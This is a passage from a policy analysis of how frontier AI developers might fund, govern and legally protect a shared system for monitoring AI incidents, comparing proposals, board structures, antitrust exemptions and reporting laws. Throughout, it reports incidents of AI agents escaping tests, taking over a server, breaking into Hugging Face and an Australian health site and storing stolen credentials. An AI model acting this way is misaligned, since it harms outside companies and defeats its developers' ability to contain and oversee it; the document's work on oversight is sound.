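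Each developer would then want to know whether its competitors' agents were escaping. Friedman expects developers to negotiate safety agreements, share tools and demand outside audits of one another, and suggests exempting this cooperation from competition law. Similarly, the Price-Anderson Act requires all American nuclear operators to contribute, up to a limit, if an accident at one reactor costs more than its operator's insurance covers. This gives them a further reason to support INPO's inspections.

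But the plan would not end free riding. In the example, monitoring is worth $150 million a year to the group, while the developer with a fifth of the liability considers only its own $30 million share, so it would still prefer the others to pay. Friedman's idea of a mutual insurer might solve this. Developers would own the insurer together, as many large American law firms own theirs, and it could offer better cover to members with safer practices. It could also make monitoring a condition of cover and include the cost in its premiums.

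Spreading the cost of a disaster might tempt developers to take more risks. Friedman's main answer is to have the other developers pay only after the one responsible has used up everything it has. That would preserve its reason to be careful, but it might also bankrupt a company whose knowledge was needed to contain the damage. The other developers could instead start paying sooner, with their payments treated as loans that the responsible company must repay.

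The formula for measuring risk needs more work. Friedman suggests basing it on computing power, model size and revenue from AI products, but these are poor measures of how careful a developer is. Adding past incidents to the formula would again penalize developers for reporting honestly.

A share of $60 billion would also exceed OpenAI's annualised revenue. A large enough disaster could therefore bankrupt the companies meant to pay for it, one after another. Capping each developer's share would prevent this, but would again leave victims with part of the loss.

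Friedman acknowledges that the plan depends more fundamentally on ordinary liability law. If courts rarely hold a developer responsible, its competitors have little to fear. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July break-in, and the outcome may show how serious the threat of liability is. Friedman's plan applies only to catastrophes, so its effect on everyday near misses would depend on developers recognizing that a small escape today could lead to an enormous bill later.

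### How the proposals compare

The proposed bodies whose funding is most independent of developers would have the least access to developers' records. Philanthropists can pay analysts but cannot give them access to a company's logs. An association of developers can get those logs, but it depends on the companies for its income. A legal duty to report would weaken this trade-off, because a body could then receive records from companies that did not control its budget. The ratings below are judgements about largely untested designs.

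| Proposal | Stability | Independence from developers | Burden on small firms | Access to developers' data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFA | Low to medium, since members could leave | Low | Unclear, and certification could be costly | Potentially good for its founders, poor for others |
| AI Assessment Fund | Medium, but income follows investment | Medium, if an outside non-profit runs it | Low | By agreement, mainly for testing models |
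| SAFE | Unclear while it remains a draft | Medium | Low if fees rise with size | Only what participants choose to report |
| AI-ISAC | Unclear, and exposed to political change | Depends on the balance between government and industry | Low if taxpayers pay | Only what participants choose to report |
| National public database | Medium, but exposed to budget cuts | High | Low, apart from any reporting duty | Poor unless the law compels reports |
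| Ring-fenced philanthropic fund | High for two or three years, then uncertain | High, though donors gain influence | None | Poor |
| Shared residual liability | High once in law, but it pays for monitoring only indirectly | Low, since developers watch one another | Potentially ruinous without a limit | Potentially good, through agreements between developers |

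## Who should control the shared system?

Whoever runs a shared monitoring system must make at least seven kinds of decisions, and the developers have a stake in each.

| Decision | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Admitting members | Members keep out a competitor, or a careless developer whose incidents they need to hear about |
| Setting fees | Small developers cannot afford to join |
| Defining incidents | A narrow definition leaves out near misses |
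| Demanding evidence | A developer sends a summary and keeps the logs |
| Issuing an alert over a member's objection | The warning arrives too late to help |
| Publishing | Outsiders never hear of a danger, or attackers hear too much |
| Penalising silence | Developers that report suffer more than those that hide |

Each developer mostly decides for itself what to disclose about its incidents. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions about the Hugging Face breach on 23 July, two days after the company had admitted its role in it, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI promised a technical report after a review overseen by its own Safety and Security Committee.

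Another incident took much longer to come out. In June, a prototype OpenAI model broke into a section of an Australian government health website that held private files. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, when it emailed a general inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

### The Frontier Model Forum's board

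The Frontier Model Forum has one class of voting members, each of which may appoint one director, according to its tax return on Siviq. In the year to June 2024 the board had five votes, apparently one for each of the four founding companies and one for the executive director. The return lists four of the five directors as independent, which on an American tax return means roughly that the organisation doesn't pay them or do business with them. These four were therefore almost certainly the companies' own employees.

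The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* lists six directors, one from each member. At least four work on policy or public affairs: Michael Sellitto at Anthropic, Owen Larter at Google DeepMind, Polina Zvyagina at Meta and Sasha Baker at OpenAI. Natasha Crampton is Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, and Nicole Foster is a director at Amazon Web Services.

Policy staff are a sensible choice for an association that writes guidance and talks to governments, but less obviously suited to deciding whether a network log shows an escaped agent. Their job also includes protecting their employer's standing with governments, which an alert could damage.

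Outsiders have no seats at the Frontier Model Forum. In 2024 its *Our mission* page promised a global advisory board with members from academia and civil society, but the version online in September 2026 doesn't mention one.

The Forum's directors sign a conflict-of-interest statement every year, and some must disclose financial interests and family ties. These measures do little about the main conflict, because everybody already knows that each director works for a company that an alert might embarrass. The return mentions no rule that directors must abstain on matters concerning their employer, though the policy may contain one. In its first year, the Forum also had no audited accounts, no whistleblower policy and no policy on how long to keep documents. These gaps are forgivable in an organisation that was still hiring its first staff, and the Forum may have fixed them since, but they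 would be serious failings in a body that held developers' incident records.

Some of the seven decisions are outside the Forum's power. Because its sharing agreement is voluntary, it presumably can't demand evidence or punish a member for keeping quiet.

The Frontier Model Forum's admission rules would also need to change. To join, a company must show a track record of safety, including a review process that can delay or suspend a model's release, according to a 2024 copy of the Forum's membership page. A monitoring system with the same condition would exclude the developers most likely to have incidents, though the condition is reasonable for a group that gives safety advice.

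### One delayed alert, five ways to decide

Suppose the Forum's six members fund a $50 million monitoring system in proportion to their revenue, so that Amazon pays 41% of the bill. Suppose also that one of Amazon's agents escapes from a test, and the system's analysts want to warn the other developers today. Amazon, which is about to launch a product, asks them to wait two weeks because it is still investigating and the first account may be wrong.

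The request has some basis, since OpenAI and Anthropic both had to correct their first accounts last summer. But the other developers may be running similar tests during those two weeks.

| Who decides | What Amazon needs to get its delay |
|---|---|
| A board with one vote per member | Two allies, or three if Amazon has to abstain |
| A board with votes in proportion to payment | One ally, if it is Alphabet, Microsoft or Meta |
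| Six company directors and seven outsiders | At least one outsider, even if every developer agrees |
| A government regulator | A sympathetic official or minister |
| An independent trust | The trustees' consent |

What happens to an alert by default could matter as much as who sits on the board. If each of the six members has one vote and sending an alert takes a majority, Amazon needs only two allies to stop it, because a three-to-three tie would leave the alert unsent. If the rules sent every alert unless a majority voted to delay it, Amazon would need three allies.

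The other directors have conflicts of interest too. They might agree because their own companies could want the same favour next month. But they also compete with Amazon, so they might be glad to send an embarrassing alert before the facts are clear. Amazon can also threaten to leave and take 41% of the budget with it, however few votes it has.

Voting in proportion to payment makes this worse. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta would together have just under 52% of the votes, so they could defeat Amazon only if all three voted against it. Anthropic and OpenAI could never change the result, although the system would depend heavily on their records. If each member's votes were capped at 25% of the total, Amazon and Alphabet would together have exactly half, and the smaller members' votes could start to affect the result.

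Companies that pay more have a fair claim to more say over how much the system spends, but it is much harder to justify giving them more say over whether others hear about their accidents. Votes could therefore be weighted by payment only on budget decisions.

A majority of outsiders, like that on FINRA's board, is a real obstacle for Amazon, but much depends on who appoints the outsiders. According to 李, the working group planning SAFA has discussed several people for its leadership, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the government's AI centre, are possible scientific advisers. The group had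 not yet approached everybody on the list.

The list is respectable and politically mixed, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are choosing the people who would oversee them, and Christiano would have an obvious conflict of interest in any case involving OpenAI. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) argues that whatever structure emerges has to be representative, transparent and accountable. Outsiders whom the developers appoint, and can decline to reappoint, would not meet that standard even if each of them were excellent.

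If a regulator controlled the shared system, Amazon would have no vote. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* also reports that, under the law Australia announced in November 2026, a new regulator could impose significant penalties on developers that don't notify the government quickly or that refuse independent checks of their models. Amazon could still lobby ministers, whose departments may depend on its cloud services.

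An independent trust would hold the money and appoint the chief analyst. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the nearest example in AI, although it helps govern a company rather than a monitor. It owns shares with no economic value that let it elect a growing number of Anthropic's seven directors, and eventually a majority, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*.

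Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their successors in consultation with it, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. A monitoring body shouldn't copy this consultation, because that would give Amazon a say in choosing the people who judge its requests. Large sums of money can also put a trust under strain. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects Anthropic's planned public share sale to put increasing pressure on its unusual structure.

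The trustees would probably refuse Amazon's request. The next time, Amazon might simply report two weeks late, and a trust without legal powers could do nothing about it.

It seems a mistake to have the board vote on urgent alerts, whatever its makeup. Under written rules, a duty analyst could send a short warning the same day, marked as preliminary, with Amazon's objection attached. Amazon could ask the analyst to withhold the method of escape until a repair existed, but not the fact that an escape had occurred. The board would review the decision afterwards. Such a rule would make it easier to honour SAFE's draft, under which no single vendor or industry segment may control the findings.

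### Separating money from findings

Capture is control of an oversight body by those it is meant to watch, and it can happen without a bribe or even a vote. For example, analysts who know that one company pays two-fifths of their salaries may soften an alert before anyone asks them to. Several safeguards can weaken the link between payment and findings, but none removes it completely.

| Safeguard | Risk it reduces | Risk it leaves |
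|---|---|---|
| Multi-year commitments | A payer walks out after an unwelcome alert | The pressure returns when commitments come up for renewal |
| Collection by a third party | A payer bargains with the analysts over its fee | Payers lobby to lower everybody's fee |
| Reserves | One departure forces immediate cuts | A long boycott uses them up |
| Published budgets | Hidden gifts, or quiet cuts to awkward work | Accounts can't reveal an alert that nobody sent |
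| Fixed terms | Members dismiss a director who offends them | The director hopes for a job with a developer afterwards |
| Conflict rules | Directors judge their own employers | Experts from the same small field think alike |
| Outside audit | Misuse of money, and unjustified delays if the auditor checks for them | The auditor sees only what developers submitted |

Commitments work better if they end in different years. If all six members renewed together, they could renegotiate the whole budget, and the body's independence, every few years. Even with staggered dates, at least 41% of the income would be at risk in the year Amazon's commitment ended. Capping any one member's share of the income would protect the analysts more than a longer contract would.

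Replacing Amazon's money for a year would take a reserve of about $20.7 million, or five months of spending. The Frontier Model Forum had net assets of $974,676 in June 2024, but that included the unpaid $500,000. It had only about $403,000 in cash and savings, less than five months of spending.

A third party can collect fees most simply when the law sets the charge. A tax office can pursue a late payer without the analysts learning who it was. In a voluntary scheme, a bank or trustee could collect the money, but with only six members the analysts would soon find out who had stopped paying.

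Budgets help only if they come out in time for people to act on them. The Forum submitted its return for the year to June 2024 in February 2025. On the same timetable, its accounts for the year that includes the Hugging Face breach would appear in February 2028. Quarterly figures would be better. They should include donated computing, because a developer that gives a body free credits is funding it, even if the body's list of dues doesn't show this.

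A fixed term protects a chief analyst best if it is long, can't be renewed and ends early only for misconduct. The analyst would also need to be barred from working for a developer for a year or two afterwards. Former staff of the US audit regulator took its inspection plans to KPMG, and AI companies can offer much higher salaries than any monitoring body.

Conflict-of-interest rules have to allow for how few experts there are. *AI Security Priorities*, by Gekker and colleagues, is a good model of openness about such conflicts. Three of its authors work for the testing firm Irregular, two of whom founded the firm and own part of it. The paper states that Irregular could profit from the recommendations and that its researchers helped to design the method. The research organisation RAND gave this statement to its independent reviewers before they began and asked them to check whether the method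 or the recommendations favoured the conflicted authors.

That procedure suits a paper, because there is time to review it. An urgent alert needs a cruder rule, under which anyone who works for the developer concerned, or recently did, leaves the decision to a colleague.

Besides a financial audit, a monitoring body would need an auditor to reopen a sample of old cases each year, review the body's decisions to delay or withhold alerts, and publish how many of those decisions seemed justified.

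### The cartel charge

On 13 September 2026 Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a cartel. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few companies both writing them and deciding how fast the technology progresses.

Gomez draws a parallel with credit rating agencies. In 1975 the US securities regulator gave official status to three of them without publishing criteria for others to qualify, and twenty-five years later there were still only three. Bond issuers also paid for the ratings, and the agencies went on to give top marks to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. Gomez's other example is European carmakers, which lobbied in the 1980s for a waiver from competition rules, arguing that cars were so complex and safety-critical that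 manufacturers had to control who sold and serviced them.

Cohere competes with the companies Gomez accuses, and it might have to meet their standards. The history still matters, especially for SAFA's plan to certify auditors. A bond issuer could switch to a more generous rating agency, and a developer that chose and paid its own auditor could likewise switch to a more lenient one. A monitoring fund that charged every developer by formula would avoid this problem. But a government regulator created the closed group of rating agencies, so official backing alone may not be enough.

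A warning desk would be a poor tool for a cartel because it wouldn't set prices or limit what anyone could build. The danger is that members could use admission rules and fees against competitors. If only members got early warnings, and members decided who could join, they could leave a competitor exposed to a danger they already knew about. Published admission criteria, a right of appeal to someone with no product to sell, and cheap or free warnings for small developers would address most of this risk.

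Other critics object to self-regulation itself. Bill Gates said in September that it was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised the idea, according to Stan. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards, The Standard's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* reported. Austin complains that nobody elected the executives making these choices, and cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. The poll suggests that the public wants more outside control, but it is little help in deciding who should sign an alert.

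### What developers say in reply

Defenders of industry control point out that developers have the engineers, the computing power and the logs. According to The Straits Times, Hassabis wanted industry to fund a standards body because the body would need a lot of money to attract the best technical staff and pay for large-scale testing. Industry insiders doubt the technical expertise and resources of the US government's AI centre, according to ETV Bharat.

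They can add that the government had its chance before the White House's executive order stalled. The administration's work since then is of little use for monitoring. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the administration's new AI framework had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by models they had not yet released. The Hugging Face breach was at least partly such an incident. The White House also planned to keep the framework private, and the companies it had consulted were essentially relying on memory.

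The lack of an alternative is a strong reason to let developers start the system now, but a weaker reason to keep them in charge once somebody has built one. The argument from expertise is also more limited than its defenders suggest. Analysts need help from developers' engineers, but those engineers can explain logs without their employers having a veto over alerts.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 15 September that accidents with any new technology were unavoidable and that the industry should have a culture of reporting them openly. That same month, OpenAI told Australia about a break-in that had happened in June. Altman may well mean what he said, but the Australian case shows that a developer can still take months to report an incident when nobody else can set the deadline.

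### The case against state control

Gomez would rather have solutions come from the public and governments, in consultation with industry, according to Karadeglia and Lord (2026), in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*. Gomez also praised President Trump's opposition to self-regulation. But Trump has called warnings about the risks of AI "hoaxes", and a federal official who wanted to publish an alarming alert about an American developer would be working for him. Another administration might want alerts that embarrassed a company it disliked. Federal funding can also run out, as it did for the state and local governments' ISAC.

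Developers may also be reluctant to confide in a body that can punish them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that Australia's announcement doesn't address limits on how the government could use companies' incident reports. The government has accepted a review that recommends exploring protections for those who report incidents and near misses. The review also recommends considering changes to criminal law, and suggests a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. A lawyer advising a developer about a near miss would want the protections to take effect before the offence.

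State control doesn't guarantee openness either. Australia has published the review's 18 recommendations but not the full report, apparently for reasons of national security.

A new regulator would make developers reluctant to report incidents, but they are already reluctant without one. OpenAI took about three months to tell Australia about the June break-in. A duty to report, with a large enough penalty, would at least give a company's lawyers a reason to favor reporting. The agency that punishes companies also doesn't have to be the one that reads the reports. American aviation has kept those roles separate for 50 years.

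Most of these objections apply to a government that runs the monitoring desk, and are weaker against one that only compels developers to pay and report. The law could set the levy, define which incidents developers must report, and penalise failures to report. An independent body with a public-interest majority could admit members, demand evidence within legal limits, send alerts and publish findings. Developers could lend it engineers and vote on the budget, but not on alerts.

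A government that disliked the alerts could still lower the levy or appoint weaker people to the board. Both actions would have to be public, unlike a phone call to pressure an official.

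## What may be shared, with whom, and under what legal protection?

A monitoring body with its own funding and an independent board would still need rules on what evidence it may share and with whom. Frontier developers already have one such set of rules in the agreement that Frontier Model Forum members signed in March 2025.

### The Forum's agreement

The agreement covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

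| What members may share | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, corrupted training data, other ways around a model's safeguards |
| Threats | Likely attackers, their methods, technical signs of an intrusion |
| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help build biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act on its own |

OpenAI could probably have shared what it discovered on 5 July as a capability of concern, since agents that take over a server show autonomy and skill at hacking. But the three categories cover weaknesses, attackers and abilities, and an unexplained alert like the one on 27 June fits none of them until someone has interpreted it.

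Members may use what they receive for nine purposes, which include testing models, improving safeguards, planning for incidents and repairing their own systems. If Anthropic shares a jailbreak, for instance, Google may generate training examples from it to teach Gemini to refuse. Anthropic would find it hard to tell whether Google had also used the material to make Gemini more capable. Warning outsiders isn't one of the nine purposes. If a member had learned through the exchange that Hugging Face was in danger, it might not have been allowed to warn the company.

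The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that, besides exchanging jailbreaks and vulnerabilities, members have used the agreement to write guidance and build test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are questions that either a scientist or an attacker might ask. It gives no counts. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares developers' safety practices, also found the details of the exchange unclear. Without exposing anybody, the Forum could publish how many alerts members sent, how many members sent at least one, and how long the alerts took.

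The Forum plans to try sharing with frontier companies that are not members. This is a good way to expand, because the Forum could receive information from a developer without vouching for its safety record. It hasn't said which companies it will invite. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) is not a member, and neither is any start-up.

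### Four levels of access

A monitoring system can send different information to different recipients. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a central clearinghouse that would receive evidence of dangerous AI capabilities and pass it to people who could prepare defences before the public heard about it. The same design works for incidents, and this table applies it to the events of July.

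| Who receives it | What they receive | When | Example from July |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's analysts | Evidence with the developer's name on it | As soon as the developer has it | OpenAI's logs of the server takeover |
| Other developers | An anonymised alert and a list of things to check | The same day | News that agents in a cyber test had taken over an internal server |
| Affected companies | Evidence about their own systems and advice on defending them | As soon as anyone identifies them | The flaw for JFrog, the stolen credentials for Hugging Face |
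| The public | A short notice, then a fuller summary | The summary after repairs | An account of the breach that leaves out the method |

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes slightly different rules for who sees what. Only governments would see details of current and planned training runs, which are commercially sensitive. Governments, developers and independent experts would all receive reports of incidents and near misses. Giving outside experts the same safety information as developers would let them check developers' explanations, such as OpenAI's first account of its agents' motives.

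Kolt and colleagues would also share information only with developers that contribute some. This discourages free riding, but it would withhold warnings from the developers that report least, and the public would suffer if one of those developers had an accident. It would be safer to send urgent alerts to every developer and reserve detailed analyses and shared tools for those that contribute. A small developer with no incidents should count as a contributor if it has promised to report any that occur.

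### Guessing who sent an alert

In a group of six members, each recipient of an anonymous alert can rule itself out, which leaves at most five possible senders. The content narrows the list further. If the alert describes an escape from a cyber test by hundreds of agents running an unreleased model, and only two other members run tests on that scale, a recipient has an even chance of guessing the sender.

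Annual statistics can also reveal which developer reported an incident. From 2027, California will publish anonymised summaries of the incidents that developers report to it. If a summary lists one loss-of-control incident and newspapers covered only one that year, readers will probably be able to tell which developer was involved.

Analysts could remove more details, combine several incidents into one alert, or wait before sending it, but each step would make the alert less useful. If they had waited a week to share the 5 July finding, other developers would have received it in the middle of the break-in.

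Rules about what recipients may do with an alert are therefore more dependable than anonymity. Members could agree not to use an alert in marketing or pass it to journalists, and a member that broke this agreement could lose access to the technical analyses. The system would protect senders better if it also took reports from cloud providers, testing firms and large customers, because an alert could then have come from any of dozens of companies.

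### What competition law allows

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to fix prices or restrict output, and exchanging sensitive business information can help them reach such agreements. A description of an escaped agent reveals little about prices, but an incident report can also contain business plans. After the July breach, OpenAI paused work on its next model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Competitors could check their own tests without knowing about the pause, and if OpenAI had told them privately, they would have learned that they could slow down too without falling behind OpenAI.

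The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal agencies that enforce these rules, said in a 2014 joint statement that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyberattacks were unlikely to cause antitrust problems. An October 2026 legal analysis, Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, treats this as a useful model for sharing AI vulnerabilities and incident reports. The statement would offer less reassurance to developers that wanted to coordinate release dates or the pace of research.

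The agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024 and asked for comments on possible replacements in February 2026 (Arnold & Porter, *Antitrust Agency Insights*, 2026). In April, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said the department wanted a strong American AI industry but also to prevent unlawful collaboration (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

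In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a limited antitrust exemption for safety work. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson promised to be "deeply suspicious" of such requests, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google didn't need a waiver. Stanley Woodward, who by then led the Justice Department's antitrust division, was considering an update to the 2014 guidance and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. None had asked to meet, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

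The Forum's members have nevertheless been cautious. Its director, Chris Meserole, testified that they took "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it, according to Just Security. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under President Biden, says legitimate safety cooperation needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Even if he is right, a company's lawyers may refuse to approve something that a court would allow. Guidance from federal agencies also can't stop private plaintiffs or state governments from suing.

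The Justice Department can review a planned collaboration in advance and state whether it intends to challenge it. Just Security objects that this often takes months, which is too slow for an urgent alert. But a monitoring system could have its standing rules reviewed once, before it opened, and then send alerts under them. It is unclear why developers that fear antitrust suits haven't at least asked for such a review.

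### A narrow exemption

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would give developers firmer protection by letting companies exchange information about defined AI security risks without violating antitrust law. Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate in July 2026. One of the risks it defines is that an AI system could substantially reduce its developer's ability to contain it or shut it down, including during testing, so the bill would probably cover an alert about escaped agents.

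A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for security purposes. It would also need internal controls on other uses of the information it received. A monitoring body could help by recording every exchange.

The bill would protect information and "assistance", a term it defines to include staff, data, hardware and other resources. That probably covers paying for analysts together. But the bill would not protect exchanges of price or cost information, so developers would need to be careful if they split the monitoring costs in proportion to AI revenue or spending on computing. An outside accountant could collect the figures and send each developer only its own invoice. The bill would not protect boycotts either, so members would be unwise to deny alerts to a competitor without a good reason.

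The exemption would also cover agreements to delay or limit AI development if companies notified the Justice Department first. This provision is much more contentious. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether a coordinated slowdown deserved special protection. Incident monitoring doesn't depend on such agreements, and a bill limited to information sharing might be easier to pass.

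Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing Bloomberg, also reported in September that the Schiff–Banks proposal was part of that bill. Lawmakers were still negotiating the bill at the end of November, so developers could not yet rely on the exemption. An American exemption would also not bind competition authorities in Europe or elsewhere.

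### Lawsuits, privacy and safe harbours

Antitrust is only one of the legal reasons to withhold a report, and the bill would do little about the others.

| What a developer fears | Would the bill help? | Another remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An antitrust suit | Yes, if the developer proves good faith | Advance review of the system's rules |
| A suit by a victim | No | A law that keeps the report itself out of court |
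| A regulator's penalty | No | A lower penalty for prompt reporting |
| A freedom of information request | Only for notices of coordinated delays | An exemption for incident reports |
| Exposing users' data | No | Removing names, or analysing logs on the developer's premises |
| Losing trade secrets | Partly, since recipients must limit other uses | Contracts with penalties for misuse |

A safe harbour should protect the report but not the conduct it describes. If OpenAI had reported the server takeover on 5 July, this protection could have stopped Hugging Face's lawyers from using the report as evidence, but they could still have asked a court for the original logs. If the protection also covered those logs, a developer could hide damaging records from a court by attaching them to a report. The protection should also depend on prompt reporting, as it does for pilots under their ten-day limit,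 and should not excuse a developer that failed to warn a victim it knew about.

A safe harbour with unclear limits would lose much of its benefit. O'Brien and colleagues expect companies to submit too many reports if they fear penalties for not reporting, and too few if they fear that the safe harbour won't cover some reports.

Receiving an alert carries some legal risk too. If a developer gets a warning about test environments, does nothing, and then has the same accident, its lawyers can no longer argue that nobody could have foreseen it. A cautious company might therefore prefer not to receive alerts, which is a reason to make receiving them compulsory for every frontier developer.

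Staying silent about incidents also carries legal risk. On 3 December 2026 the Justice Department issued guidance that companies should have rigorous controls on their AI and quickly detect and fix problems (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). A record of prompt reports could help a developer show prosecutors that its controls worked.

Privacy is a problem because incident evidence often includes other people's information. A transcript may contain a customer's private documents, and the files that OpenAI's agents stored outside the company contained Hugging Face's credentials. Just Security notes that companies trying to catch distillation could usefully exchange signs of suspicious accounts, hashed prompts and the networks that requests came from. Hashing turns a prompt into a short code, so two companies can check whether they received an identical prompt without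 showing each other the text. But changing a single letter produces a different code, and somebody who guesses a prompt can confirm the guess by hashing it.

To investigate a serious incident, analysts will probably need to read the originals. They could read them on the developer's premises, as METR did at OpenAI, and take away only their conclusions and the evidence that a victim needs. This protects users' data well but gives the developer control over access, so the analysts would need a legal or contractual right to enter.

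### Current duties to report

California and the European Union already have reporting laws in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | Events covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Mostly death, injury or catastrophe |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | Serious safety incidents |
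| EU AI Act | Duties in force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Serious incidents |

Missing SB 53's deadlines can bring penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to McGuireWoods (2025). The law defines critical safety incidents to include harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). According to a California Assembly analysis, the threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

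*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the Hugging Face breach caused no deaths or injuries and that California said it did not meet the threshold. In August OpenAI asked for a stronger law, under which developers would monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). That would cover a breach like July's, but it might not cover the alert of 27 June, which had not yet involved another company's systems.

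Reporting deadlines matter as much as definitions. If all three laws had covered the server takeover that OpenAI discovered on 5 July, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. The EU code's deadline would have fallen between 7 and 20 July.

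Even a prompt report would have gone to a government office, which would still have had to warn other developers. SB 53 requires little information that an analyst could use. According to the statutory text on Counsel Stack, a report must include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use of a model. New York or California could make these reports far more useful by passing them to a monitoring body the same day.

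The EU's code of practice is more demanding. Developers that sign it must update the authorities on an incident every four weeks until it is resolved, send a final report within 60 days of resolving it, and keep their records for at least five years. They must also look for incidents in the media and public databases, and give users and other companies a way to report them. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025, though the AI Act still applies to Meta. It is less clear how far the Act applies to a research model that a developer never puts on the European market, like the one in the July breach.

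These rules could soon change in the United States. Illinois has adopted a framework similar to California's, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). The federal FRONTIER Act would require incident reports nationally and replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November, one of the bill's authors, Lori Trahan, was revising it to widen incident reporting and override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

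*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) notes that an earlier draft of the federal legislation had penalties of up to $1 million a day. At the maximum rate, the developer in the earlier example, which stood to lose $4 million by reporting, would owe $5 million after five days without reporting.

### Does compulsion discourage sharing?

The Frontier Model Forum warns that reporting duties can discourage sharing. It also objects to deadlines that assume a developer has already found the cause of an incident, because these produce unreliable reports. Both concerns are reasonable, but they are mostly reasons to write the duties carefully.

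A developer's lawyers would tell staff to stop alerting competitors to strange activity if a regulator could later use those messages to prove that the developer knew about an incident and reported it late. A law could prevent this by counting the reporting deadline from when the developer itself finds that an incident must be reported, whether or not it has told anyone, and by barring regulators from using shared alerts as evidence. Developers would then gain nothing by withholding alerts from the exchange.

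The deadline problem is even simpler to solve, because a developer could send a few sentences within 72 hours and explain the cause later, much as the EU code separates first reports from final ones.

The case against relying on voluntary sharing is stronger because it has failed in real cases. OpenAI had an agreement and a channel for sharing in July, but Anthropic began its review only after the public announcement. Google told three victims about Gemini's break-ins but did not inform the public. The Forum's brief gives no example of a reporting law that reduced sharing, although it was probably too early for its members to have one from AI.

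A proposal to make reporting compulsory for severe incidents and voluntary for near misses drew support at a meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*. Voluntary reporting is reasonable for minor anomalies. But developers should have to report agents that take over a server or leave a test environment, even if they harm nobody, because a developer can easily recognise such events and others can act on them.

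### Developers and victims outside the group

Small developers are the easiest outsiders to include. They can receive the anonymised alerts at almost no cost, and the Schiff–Banks bill would protect them just as it would the largest companies. They lack staff to act on an alert, so the system should send them clear instructions and give them someone to call.

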